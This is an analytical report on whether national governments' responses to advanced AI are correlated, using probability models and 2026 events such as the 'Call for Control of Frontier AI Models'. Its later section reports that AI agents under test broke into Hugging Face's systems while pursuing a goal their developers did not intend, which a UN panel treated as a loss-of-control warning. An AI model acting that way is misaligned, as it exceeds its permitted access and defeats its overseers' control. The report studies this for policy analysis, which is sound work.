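# Correlation between national governments' responses to advanced AI, and the likelihood of coordinated action

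## The question, and what counts as taking AI seriously

A handful of countries are developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI), but its effects would cross every border. There is no world government to decide on a response, so each national government decides for itself whether to treat the technology as out of the ordinary. Most have reasons to put the matter off, because it is technical, its timing is uncertain and other business is pressing. An observer might therefore give any one government a low chance of responding seriously. What would that imply about governments as a group?

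If governments decided independently and each was unlikely to respond seriously to AI, the chance of several doing so at once would be tiny, because it would be the product of their individual chances. In practice, governments read the same news, watch one another and fear one another. If those ties make them move together, several may be far more likely to respond at once than that product suggests. The strength of this correlation therefore matters when estimating the chance of coordinated action on AI, meaning measures that governments take because others take them too.

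### Where the question comes from

An older question about competence underlies this one. In a 2013 forum post, *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, Luke Muehlhauser asked whether political and corporate leaders would cope with human-level AI without special help. Muehlhauser was then running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian organisation that studies the risks of AI smarter than humans. There were grounds for concern because leaders had mishandled the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War, and because AI might arrive too suddenly for anyone to prepare.

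Muehlhauser also set out an argument for hope, without endorsing it, and credited its structure to the researcher Carl Shulman. If visible signals precede powerful AI, leaders will probably take safety measures, as they did against asteroids. Such signals probably will precede it, since AI performance in fields like vision, speech and games has mostly improved smoothly. Leaders will therefore probably take safety measures, and things should then go well. Muehlhauser took little comfort from this argument because leaders often fail to act despite plenty of warning, the measures they take would probably be insufficient, and he put the chance of no visible signals at all above 10%.

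The argument treats "elites" as a single body and assumes, without saying so, that governments' responses are correlated. Signals visible to one government are usually visible to all, so if signals move governments, they should move many at about the same time. The optimists have so far been right about the signals. China's premier, Li Qiang, has warned that the world risks "losing control" of frontier technologies such as AI, according to eNCA's *US, China, EU* (2026). In a transcript published by the MP Liam Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the British prime minister reads aloud from a letter by the government's AI Security Institute. The institute wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development". The remaining dispute is over what governments do once they have seen the signals.

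In a follow-up post, *Elites and AI* (2013), Muehlhauser answered the original question with "probably not" and collected other people's opinions, warning that the sample did not represent any particular group. The opinion most relevant to governments came from the economist James Miller, who imagined the American and Chinese militaries each choosing between a slow, safer path to superhuman AI and a fast, more dangerous one. Each does better by going fast whichever path the other takes, so both may race even though both understand that haste could destroy the world. The economist Robin Hanson called Miller's assumptions extreme but gave no reasons. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, was more hopeful. He thought it would become fairly clear some time in advance, perhaps years, that human-level AI was coming, and that governments would grow more concerned about safety as this became clear.

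The responses of Miller's two governments are as closely correlated as possible. Both see the danger and make enormous sacrifices to act on it, yet the outcome is worse than if neither had noticed. Evidence that governments will recognize the danger together is therefore not yet evidence that they will restrain AI.

MIRI then tried to put the competence question on a historical footing. It asked Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, to examine how policy-makers had handled earlier risks, and promised in advance to publish the whole email exchange whatever it contained. The summary, MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?*, uses the abbreviation for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Muehlhauser and Sinick chose cases by their likeness to AGI on six points:

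- the threat may arrive at an unpredictable time;
- the world has very little experience of it;
- a good outcome may need difficult global coordination;
- adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance;
- policy-makers have strong personal incentives to solve the problem;
- failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

Several obvious candidates failed this test. Climate change harms mostly poor people in poor countries, so policy-makers have little personal reason to act. Geomagnetic storms, which can damage satellites and power grids, were too small. Even the highest estimate of their damage was $1.5 trillion over fifty years, compared with about $13 trillion in losses to Americans alone from the 2008 crisis. Smallpox was eradicated in 1979 through global coordination, but the world had known the disease for millennia.

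The financial crisis was a closer match, and Sinick judged it a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers would deal with AI successfully. It hurt a broad range of people, including many in power, who still failed to foresee and prevent it. Sinick pointed to overconfidence and neglect of unlikely disasters. Senior officials, for example, had brushed aside the regulator Brooksley Born's warnings about excessive borrowing. Sinick also pointed to a bystander effect, in which nobody dealt with risks that fell outside every agency's remit. On the Cuban missile crisis, Sinick argued that even a 1% chance of all-out nuclear war would count against the leaders involved. By contrast, the response to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, may have been surprisingly swift.

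This evidence is thin, as MIRI acknowledged. The verdict on the financial crisis rests on one book, by the economist Alan Blinder, and the work on CFCs rests on the first hundred pages of another. Sinick had voiced optimism in Muehlhauser's survey, which perhaps gives the gloomier findings a little extra weight. The financial crisis was largely a failure inside one country, the missile crisis depended on a few leaders, and smallpox and CFCs needed the cooperation of dozens of states, but Sinick asked of each how well "policy-makers" had done. Even a thorough version of the study would therefore estimate something like the chance that a typical government copes, and would show very little about whether governments cope, or fail, at the same time. The bystander effect is the only finding that bears directly on this. Between states, it would mean that one government does less because another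 has taken up the work, which would make their responses differ.

### A ladder of seriousness

"Taking AI seriously" can mean anything from giving a speech to signing a treaty, so an estimate of its likelihood means little without a defined threshold. It helps to rank government actions by how much a government must give up to take them, from least to most.

Talk is the lowest level of taking AI seriously. eNCA reported that on September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. This was a formal order from a head of state, but it committed the government only to a change of wording.

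Offices and strategies come next. One example is Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 to test advanced models. The government has to fund its staff and computing time, and its findings can be unwelcome. In November 2026 the institute described current safety methods as having "significant limitations" and saw no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). But testing models does not in itself give an institute the power to stop a company from releasing one.

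Heavy spending and binding domestic rules rank above these. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and part of it covers general-purpose models that pose what it calls "systemic risk". Companies must comply whether or not any other government legislates. European firms, afraid of falling further behind American and Chinese rivals, later won a delay to the rules on high-risk systems, which shows that binding rules carry a real economic cost.

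The top rung consists of limits that a government accepts on condition that other states accept them too. By December 2026, no government had taken this step for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, but governments had taken it for CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The protocol would bind the states that ratified it only once there were at least eleven of them, together accounting for two-thirds of estimated world consumption.

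In this report, a government's response counts as serious if it takes substantial action (through spending, law, a binding order or a diplomatic commitment) on the premise that AI is far more powerful or dangerous than ordinary software. Talk alone doesn't count, and a new office counts only to the extent that its budget or powers are substantial. Domestic rules are usually substantial enough, but they may not rest on this premise, since a government can regulate a chatbot much as it regulates a toy.

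This definition doesn't specify the purpose of the act, and a government can climb every rung but the top one in order to win a race. The "AI Action Plan" that the White House published in July 2025 lists more than 90 measures to speed up development. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues similarly in *The AI Balance of Power*. Segal writes that if current trends in model performance hold, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years and would transform geopolitics, so policymakers should keep the American lead by building strong relationships with the laboratories and a regulatory environment that supports innovation. It would be hard to say that someone with this view doesn't take AI seriously. On the Chinese side, Asia Times (2026) reported a consensus among commentators that tighter American controls would only push Chinese firms towards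 self-sufficiency. Some observers of such dynamics have wondered whether it would be safer for governments not to pay attention to AI.

The top rung differs from the others because a government that accepts a mutual limit gives up some freedom to get ahead of others. But accepting a limit doesn't prove good faith, since a state might sign to slow a rival whose compliance is easier to check than its own.

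### Similar, correlated and coordinated responses

In July 2026, Chinese regulations on AI companions took effect, aimed at curbing emotional dependency. Two months later, after a spate of suicides linked to children's use of such systems, the European Commission proposed banning chatbots from simulating relationships in ways that create emotional dependency. The two responses are similar, but we can't determine from the texts alone whether the Commission learned from China, both reacted to the same kind of harm, or each had its own reasons. The similarity only describes what two governments did on one occasion, after the event.

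Two governments' responses to advanced AI are correlated if learning what one has done should change an observer's estimate of what the other will do. A shared shock, imitation or rivalry can produce this correlation, even between governments that don't communicate with each other.

Coordination requires that each government acts because the other does. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which neither could have done alone. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts side by side. They match almost word for word, except that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese State Council an "AI" one. Coordinated measures can also be quite different from each other. For example, one state might open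 its laboratories to inspectors, and another might lift a trade restriction in return.

The chance that governments will both act depends on how correlated their decisions are, as well as on how likely each is to act. Suppose two governments each have a 10% chance of responding seriously in the next few years. If they decide independently, there is a 1% chance that both respond. If they always decide alike, that chance rises to 10%, although neither has become more likely to act. If each holds back whenever the other moves, they never both respond.

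If the two governments always make the same decision, the chance that neither responds rises in this example from 81% to 90%, and there is no longer any chance that only one does. Whether losing lone responses is a gain depends on the problem. Correlation helps with a treaty that needs both signatures, because a lone responder is worth little. It does harm where one alert government could protect everybody, e.g. by finding a dangerous flaw and publishing the remedy.

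### Where four governments stood in late 2026

The European Union counts here as one government because it legislates for its member states. It had gone furthest in binding law, though with the delay already mentioned. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen planned to invite the main laboratories to discuss how to support industry efforts to "pace the frontier". European firms were warier, fearing that a slowdown would lock in the dominance of large American companies.

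The United States had no federal AI statute. Under an order of June 2026, developers could choose to let the government see their strongest models up to 30 days early, and on September 29 the heads of major AI companies pledged independent audits and board-level oversight. eNCA reported that Trump called the pledge "morally binding", but it carries no penalties. American export controls on technology for China are binding and costly, which puts the United States at the same level as the European Union, but they are meant to hold back a competitor.

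China had detailed binding rules on how people use AI, and Xi had called for AI to remain "always under human control". But analysts at the Oxford China Policy Lab, quoted by eNCA, said a general pause or deliberate slowdown was outside mainstream Chinese policy. Some in China found calls for a pause or slowdown hard to justify because they believed American export controls had already constrained the country's AI development for years. The September agreement with Washington committed both sides to open the incident channel and, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), to exchange views on risks and benefits, but it did not limit either side's development of AI.

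Britain had a respected testing institute and no dedicated AI statute, yet its government was asking for the most. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham urged nations to rally behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants an agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. This "Manchester Compact" would call for independent safety checks, incident reporting and a human ability to intervene (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

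## How correlation changes the odds that several governments respond

Few pairs of governments make decisions completely independently or always make the same ones. The correlation ρ (rho) measures how strongly two governments' decisions are related. It is 0 if they decide independently, 1 if they always do the same thing, and negative if one tends to act when the other does not.

### Two governments

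Let p₁ and p₂ be the marginal probabilities, meaning the chance that each government responds seriously whatever the other does. Then

P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the chance that both governments act if their decisions are independent, and the second corrects it for correlation. The square root is largest when each government is as likely to act as not, and it falls to zero when either government's decision is certain, since a certain decision cannot vary with anything else. Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022) point out in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* that for two yes-or-no events, the two probabilities and ρ fully determine the odds of the four possible outcomes (both act, only the first, only the second, neither).

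If two governments each have a 10% chance of responding and act independently, there is a 1% chance that both respond and an 81% chance that neither does. With a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the chance that both respond rises to 5.5% (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09), and the chance that neither does rises to 85.5%.

On the same numbers, if the first government responds, the chance that the second does too is 5.5% divided by 10%, or 55%. If the first does not respond, the second's chance drops only from 10% to 5%. Seeing the first government respond should therefore change an observer's forecast for the second much more than seeing it do nothing, because inaction was the likely outcome anyway.

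ρ is often unknown, but P(both) still has limits, which Miralles-Dolz and colleagues take from the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. P(both) cannot exceed the smaller of the two probabilities, and it cannot fall below p₁ + p₂ − 1, or below zero if that sum is negative. If two governments each have a 10% chance of responding, the chance that both respond is between 0% and 10%.

If two governments differ in how likely they are to respond, the chance that both do can't exceed the chance that the more reluctant one does. Suppose one has a 30% chance of responding and the other 5%. *Temperature Anomalies and Climate Physical Risk in Portfolio Construction* (2026) proves the limits on ρ for such unequal pairs by a method that amounts to drawing one random number between 0 and 1 for both. The first government acts if the number is above 0.70 and the second if it is above 0.95, so the reluctant government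 never acts alone. This gives the highest possible correlation, yet P(both) is only 5% and ρ only 0.35, because the more willing government still often acts alone. A correlation of 1 is possible only between governments that are equally likely to act. Choosing ρ without checking these limits can produce impossible probabilities. In an example from Miralles-Dolz and colleagues, two events with chances of 30% and 20% and an assumed ρ of −1 have a calculated joint probability of −12%. The lowest possible ρ for those two events is about −0.33.

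When two governments are each unlikely to respond, their responses can be only slightly negatively correlated. *Bernoulli Correlations and Cut Polytopes* (2017) gives the lowest possible ρ for two unlikely events of equal probability p as −p/(1−p), which is about −0.11 at p = 0.1. At that correlation the two governments never respond together, but the chance of a joint response would be only 1% even if they were independent. Positive correlation can raise that chance as much as tenfold, to 10%. Assuming independence is therefore much more likely to badly underestimate the chance of a joint response than to badly overestimate it, at least while each government remains unlikely to act.

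### Five governments

An agreement on frontier AI might need more than two governments, and the formula for pairs doesn't extend to larger groups without a further assumption. Pólya urn models provide a simple one. According to *Distributions to model overdispersed count data* (Coly, Yao and colleagues, 2016), the mathematician George Pólya designed these urns with infectious disease in mind, so that drawing one "infected" individual would raise the chance of drawing another.

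An urn that starts with one red ball and nine black balls can model this correlation. Each draw represents one government, and red means that it responds seriously. After each draw, the ball goes back with ten more of the same colour. The first government has a 10% chance of responding. If it responds, the urn then holds 11 red balls out of 20, so the second government's chance is 55%. If it doesn't, the urn holds one red ball out of 20, so the chance is 5%. These are the figures for the pair with ρ = 0.5, and three more draws extend them to five governments.

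The chance that all five respond is 1/10 × 11/20 × 21/30 × 31/40 × 41/50, or about 2.4%. The chance that none does is 9/10 × 19/20 × 29/30 × 39/40 × 49/50, or about 79%. Before anyone draws a ball, each government has a 10% chance of responding and every pair has the same correlation, regardless of the order in which they draw.

Statisticians call the resulting distribution the beta-binomial. It has two parameters, α and β, which here are the starting numbers of red and black balls divided by the number added after each draw, so α = 0.1 and β = 0.9. Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori, in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, give the conversions p = α/(α+β) and ρ = 1/(α+β+1), which return 0.1 and 0.5. They also derive the chance that the next government responds once i others have responded and j have not:

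(p(1−ρ) + iρ) / (1 + (i+j−1)ρ)

If the first two governments respond, the third has a 70% chance of responding. If only one of the first two responds, the third's chance is 37%. If the first four all fail to respond, the fifth's chance is 2%.

| Outcome among five governments, each with a 10% chance | Independent (ρ = 0) | Correlated (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None responds | 59% | 79% |
| At least one responds | 41% | 21% |
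| At least two respond | 8.1% | 13.0% |
| At least three respond | 0.9% | 8.4% |
| All five respond | 0.001% | 2.4% |

The average number of governments responding is 0.5 in both columns. Correlation only changes how the responses bunch. It halves the chance that anyone acts at all, and it makes a response by three or more about ten times as likely. Given that somebody responds, the average number of responders is 2.4 in the correlated case and 1.2 in the independent one. (Whether three serious governments would then agree on anything is a separate matter.)

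Researchers have also found bunching at both extremes where they have enough data to look for it. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models from seven families answer 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were right on 290 questions and all nine were wrong on 51. If the models had erred independently at the same individual rates, all nine would have been right on about 29 questions and all nine wrong on fewer than one.

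The exact figures in the table depend on the urn, however, because the correlation between pairs doesn't determine the odds for three or more. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) makes this point about a jury of three AI models giving stock tips. Suppose instead that half the time a single draw, with a 10% chance of red, decides for all five governments, and the other half of the time each decides independently. Every government still has a 10% chance of responding, and every pair still has a ρ of 0.5. But the chance that all five respond is now 5.0% instead of 2.4%, the chance of at least three is 5.4% instead of 8.4%, and the chance of at least one is 25% instead of 21%. Compared with independence, both mechanisms make it more likely that at least three governments respond and less likely that any do, but the exact percentages are not reliable.

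### The effective number of governments

Five governments that tend to move together offer less variety than five that do not. Hisakado and colleagues' formula for the variance of the number of responses (its average squared distance from the mean) makes it 1 + (n−1)ρ times as large as under independence, where n is the number of governments. For five governments and ρ = 0.5 that is a factor of three. The share of governments responding is then as erratic as it would be among

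n / (1 + (n−1)ρ) = 5/3 ≈ 1.67

independent governments. This is the effective number of independent governments. However large n becomes, it cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. All 193 members of the United Nations, if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, would amount to 1.99.

The errors of Kohli's nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent votes. The last four models added to the panel contributed only 0.22 of a vote in total. Clemen and Winkler (1985) had found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that, for estimates in general, a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

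This limits what an observer can learn by counting governments. If ρ is 0.5, five governments that have all ignored AI provide less evidence that governments ignore AI than two independent ones would, and a single change in circumstances could lead all five to act. The effective number measures variation and cannot replace the actual number for other purposes, so an agreement among five states still needs five signatures. It also does not reproduce the table's probabilities, since 1.67 independent governments at 10% each would have a 16% chance of producing at least one response, whereas the urn gives 21%.

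### Influence and shared uncertainty

In the urn, one government's response directly raises the next one's chance of responding. This is causal correlation, in which one government's actions change another's through imitation, pressure or fear. Evidential correlation needs no contact between governments. It arises because an observer doesn't know some fact that affects them all.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the dangers of AI become plain to governments within the next few years. If they do, each government has a 50% chance of responding, independently of the others. If they don't, no government responds. Each government's overall chance is 10%, as before, but the chance that two given governments both respond is 20% × 50% × 50%, or 5%, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.44. An observer who sees one government respond can infer that the danger has become plain, and should raise the estimate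 for every other government to 50%, even though no government has influenced another.

This correlation depends on what the forecaster knows. A second observer, who already knows that the danger is plain, would give each government a 50% chance and treat them as independent. Both observers would be right to use the ρ they do. The correlation also depends on how much the unknown fact changes each government's chance of responding. Suppose the observer is unsure only whether every government's chance is 2% or 18%, and considers the two equally likely. The average is still 10%, but ρ is just 0.07, and the chance that two governments both respond rises only from 1% to 1.6%. Shared uncertainty produces strong correlation only if the unknown fact could mean the difference between near-certain inaction and a real prospect of response.

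The urn is mathematically equivalent to a model of this second kind. In that model, all five governments have the same hidden chance of responding, drawn from a beta distribution with α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, and each decides independently. The hidden chance is below 1% about 62% of the time and above one half about 8% of the time. The number of governments responding has exactly the distribution in the table, even though this model doesn't involve adding balls.

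Statisticians studying accidents and disease found this equivalence a century ago. Coly and colleagues recount that they distinguished "true" contagion, where one case causes another, from "false" contagion, where cases cluster because some people or places are at higher risk. Greenwood and Yule's 1920 model of false contagion and Eggenberger and Pólya's 1923 model of true contagion produced the same distribution. Counts of how many governments responded in each of several episodes would likewise not distinguish influence from shared circumstances. The order and timing of their responses would be more informative.

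The best evidence that the second source can be large comes from corporate debt. In *Frailty Correlated Default*, Duffie, Eckner and colleagues (2009) studied 2,793 American companies between 1979 and 2004 and asked how often many of them default at about the same time. Their model included what an analyst could observe, such as interest rates and each firm's debts and share price, and a hidden factor that affected every firm's risk. As this factor changed over time, it raised or lowered all the firms' risks together. Its current level was also uncertain, so a forecaster who misjudged one firm's risk was likely to misjudge the others in the same direction. This second effect would remain even if the factor stopped changing, and in an illustrative example the two effects were similar in size.

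Leaving out the hidden factor made extreme losses look much less likely than they were. Of 1,813 firms active at the start of 1998, 195 defaulted within five years. A model without the factor gave that many defaults a negligible probability. In the model that included it, the total was at roughly the 91st percentile of the forecast, which is high but not astonishing. Conventional estimates of the worst losses were about a tenth of what they should have been. Government policies differ from corporate defaults, but forecasting them separately would involve the same mistake. Multiplying separate estimates for Washington, Beijing and Brussels assumes that if the first estimate is too low, the others are no more likely to be too low.

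Miralles-Dolz and colleagues mathematically distinguish correlation between events from dependence between an analyst's uncertainties about the events' probabilities. They show that this dependence can change the answer as much as correlation between the events can.

The distinction matters most to someone trying to change what governments do. An advocate might win over one government through a personal friendship with its leader. If the correlation is causal, as in the urn, the other governments then become more likely to respond. If it comes entirely from the observer's uncertainty about how plain the danger will be, they don't, because the friendship is not evidence about the danger. A response that follows a frightening incident, however, is evidence about the circumstances of other governments.

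Influence between governments can also raise the marginal probabilities. Suppose two governments each have a 10% chance of acting on their own initiative, and that if only one does so, the other follows half the time. The chance that at least one acts is 19%, the same as without any following. The chance that both act rises from 1% to 10%, and each government's overall chance rises from 10% to 14.5%. The rule that correlation makes a first response less likely applies when the marginal probabilities stay fixed, so it matters whether a forecaster's 10% already includes the effect of other governments or is the chance that a government would act on its own initiative.

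### Why ρ is hard to estimate

The most direct way to estimate ρ would be to look at many past occasions on which governments could have responded to something like AI, but there are very few. If two governments each had a 10% chance of responding on each of ten occasions, the chance of never seeing them respond together would be 90% if their responses were independent and 57% if ρ were 0.5. Ten occasions without a joint response would favour independence over ρ = 0.5 by odds of only about 1.6 to 1. Even with thousands of companies to observe, Duffie and colleagues relied on 25 years of data because defaults are rare.

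Adding countries helps less than it might seem. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, found that geographical closeness and shared cultural ancestry often explain more than half of the variation between nations in measures of economic development and values. They then simulated data in which neighbouring countries were strongly similar but the two national characteristics being compared had no causal link. An analysis that treated each country as a separate data point found a link up to 77% of the time. A study of why governments respond to AI could easily produce false links in the same way.

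Their result also implies that ρ varies between pairs of governments, because some pairs of nations have much more in common than others. An average over pairs can hide this. Suppose that each of five governments has a 10% chance of responding, and that three of them form a bloc that always acts as one while the other two are independent of it and of each other. The average correlation across the ten pairs is 0.3. A beta-binomial model with that ρ gives a 0.8% chance that all five respond, but the true chance is 0.1%, because the two outsiders would have to respond independently. If those two are the leading AI powers, the average correlation is nearly useless.

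Public opinion shows some sign of such a split. Surveys in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. This is weak evidence about ρ, because governments don't simply do what survey respondents want, but it suggests that the pairs of governments easiest to bring together may not include the United States and China, the pair that matters most.

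The correlation can also change over time. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* describes how official interest had cooled by 2025, when the American vice president, JD Vance, told an international summit that his speech was not about AI safety. The article offers several possible causes, which affect ρ differently. An election that brings a sceptical party to power pulls one country's response away from the others. A growing sense of competition over AI could cause many governments to lose interest at once. By September 2026 the same American administration was agreeing with China to set up a channel for AI incidents, so a ρ estimated from one year's behaviour might not have held the next year.

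There is also no reason to expect ρ to be the same at every level of seriousness. Declarations commit governments to little and leaders copy them easily, so they could be highly correlated while budgets and laws are not. At the most serious level, governments can partly design the correlation themselves. If two states sign a treaty that binds neither until both have ratified it, then ρ for being bound is exactly 1, however different their reasons for ratifying.

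Finally, ρ may be negative. One government might do less because another is already testing the most dangerous models, or might see a rival's restraint as a chance to get ahead. The beta-binomial model excludes this possibility because, as Hisakado and colleagues note, a model in which everyone shares a hidden, varying chance cannot produce a negative correlation. The sign may also depend on which responses are counted. If one government limits its laboratories and another responds by spending heavily on its own, the correlation is positive for serious responses of any kind, but not for restraint.

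A forecaster can still use ranges instead of single values, as Miralles-Dolz and colleagues recommend, but the resulting range is wide. If each of two governments has between a 5% and 20% chance of responding, and ρ is anywhere from 0 to 0.6, the chance that both respond is between 0.25% and 13.6%.

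## When one event reaches every government at once

Governments that never consult one another can still respond together if the same event reaches all of them at about the same time. Such an event, called a common shock, can be a reactor accident, a pandemic, or a warning from people officials have reason to believe. The result is evidential correlation between the governments' responses.

### How a shock turns into policy

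In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events". These are sudden and fairly rare, they cause harm or suggest that greater harm could follow, and policy-makers learn of them at virtually the same time as the public. One such event can affect many governments at once, because officials who learn of a danger from the news learn of it at the same time as their counterparts abroad.

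News agencies carry the story across borders, and scientists and advisers who know one another tell leaders what it means. But the story competes with other news. Eisensee and Strömberg, in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), examined how the American government responded to about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. Relief depended partly on whether a disaster coincided with other big stories, such as the Olympic Games. A government busy with an election or a war can likewise give little attention to a worldwide shock.

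Leaders who do notice have a short time to act. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) calls this a policy window, a period when a recognized problem, a ready-made proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. To act jointly, governments also need an occasion to do so. An already scheduled summit helps a great deal, because leaders can seldom arrange a new one before the window closes.

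Suppose that each government pays close attention to AI for eight weeks in every three years, or about 5% of the time. If two governments' periods of attention are independent, they will overlap for an average of about three days in those three years. If one shock triggers both, they will overlap for the full eight weeks. A common shock can therefore make joint action much more likely, even if no government pays attention for longer.

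The windows also tend to close at about the same time. Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that people become alarmed about a new problem, realize what solving it would cost, and then get bored, usually before it is solved. Public attention can move on quickly. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (2019) that a leading Twitter hashtag stayed in the top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Officials remember problems for longer, but they answer to the same public. Downs expected the agencies and programmes that governments create during the alarm to outlast it.

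When an event draws attention, governments take easy measures more readily than difficult ones. In *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (2003), Jones, Sulkin and Larsen compared how news coverage, congressional hearings, laws and budgets change over time. They found that the harder it is to get a decision through an institution, the longer its output stays the same and the more abruptly it eventually changes. After a shock, many governments may therefore make similar speeches within days, while their laws change at different times or not at all, because each government faces different obstacles.

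Events also change policy more when an organized group is ready with demands, as Birkland found for disasters in the United States. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a deadlock of more than a decade in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. No comparable lobby pressed for action after hurricanes, and policy changed much less.

### From a break-in to a joint statement

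In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) dates the breach to between May and July, while Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) dates it to July.

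Heads of government issued their joint statement about two months after the breach, by which time people inside the industry had raised the alarm. In the second week of September, Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of this within a decade above 10%. More than 1,000 AI workers in the United States signed an appeal to slow down. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI also called for slower development, though Mark Zuckerberg of Meta distanced his company from them, according to AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026).

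Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said that if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, the government would have stepped in. The Norwegian technology site Digi.no reported on September 16 in *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that the warnings had prompted him to contact colleagues abroad about a political response, and that he was ready to discuss it at the UN General Assembly the following week. The same worries in Washington and Beijing had put AI at the top of the agenda for the coming meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

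Støre recruited some signatories by text message. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed to join within ten minutes. Støre's message influenced Carney directly, so the September wave was not purely a response to a common shock. But Carney was probably ready to agree before the message arrived, because ten minutes leaves little time for persuasion and he was discussing AI regulation with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, at around the same time.

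On September 21, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its assessment of the break-in, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). The UN General Assembly had set up the 40-expert panel a year earlier. The panel found that three conditions had come together in a real system rather than a laboratory: an AI system had a goal its developers did not intend, it had the ability to pursue that goal, and its surroundings allowed it to. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents. It released the brief unedited so that leaders arriving in New York would have it. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported the warning the same day.

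Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, also published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" that day. Støre had been preparing the Call since at least September 16, so the panel's brief can't have caused it. The laboratories' warnings fit the timing better. The Call mentions AI systems that had gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems" and the fears of "leading scientists and executives", which suggests that the break-in made the executives' warnings easier to believe.

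The UN meeting gave leaders an occasion to act together, but that alone was not enough. During the same week of the General Assembly a year earlier, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, had petitioned for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026, as Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) reported. No comparable group of serving heads of government took up the cause that week. On September 16, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres ruled out an AI summit the following week because there was no time to prepare one, so a short statement was about as much as the leaders could agree on.

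Observers disagreed about what the shock meant. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and sidelined ordinary company liability. The panel had in fact offered both readings. It called neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson, but worried more about how companies train agents. Which reading a government accepts affects how much it needs other governments to act. A government that blames OpenAI's carelessness can tighten its own liability law, whereas one that fears uncontrollable agents has more reason to want limits everywhere.

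The subject stayed prominent all week. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) records that Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI on September 22, and that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council the next day. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, welcomed the week's appeals but thought they were short of practical solutions.

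### Who signed the Call, and who did not

The President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) sets out three requests. Companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds.

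Press counts of the signatories differ because there were more signatories than countries. The 22 signatories at launch represented 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The Finnish announcement, the President of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission, probably by overlooking Finland's second signature. Aguirre wrote of 22 countries, counting each signatory as a separate country. The Queenslander's *Australia joins global calls to rein in AI expansion* (2026) referred only to "more than 20" leaders.

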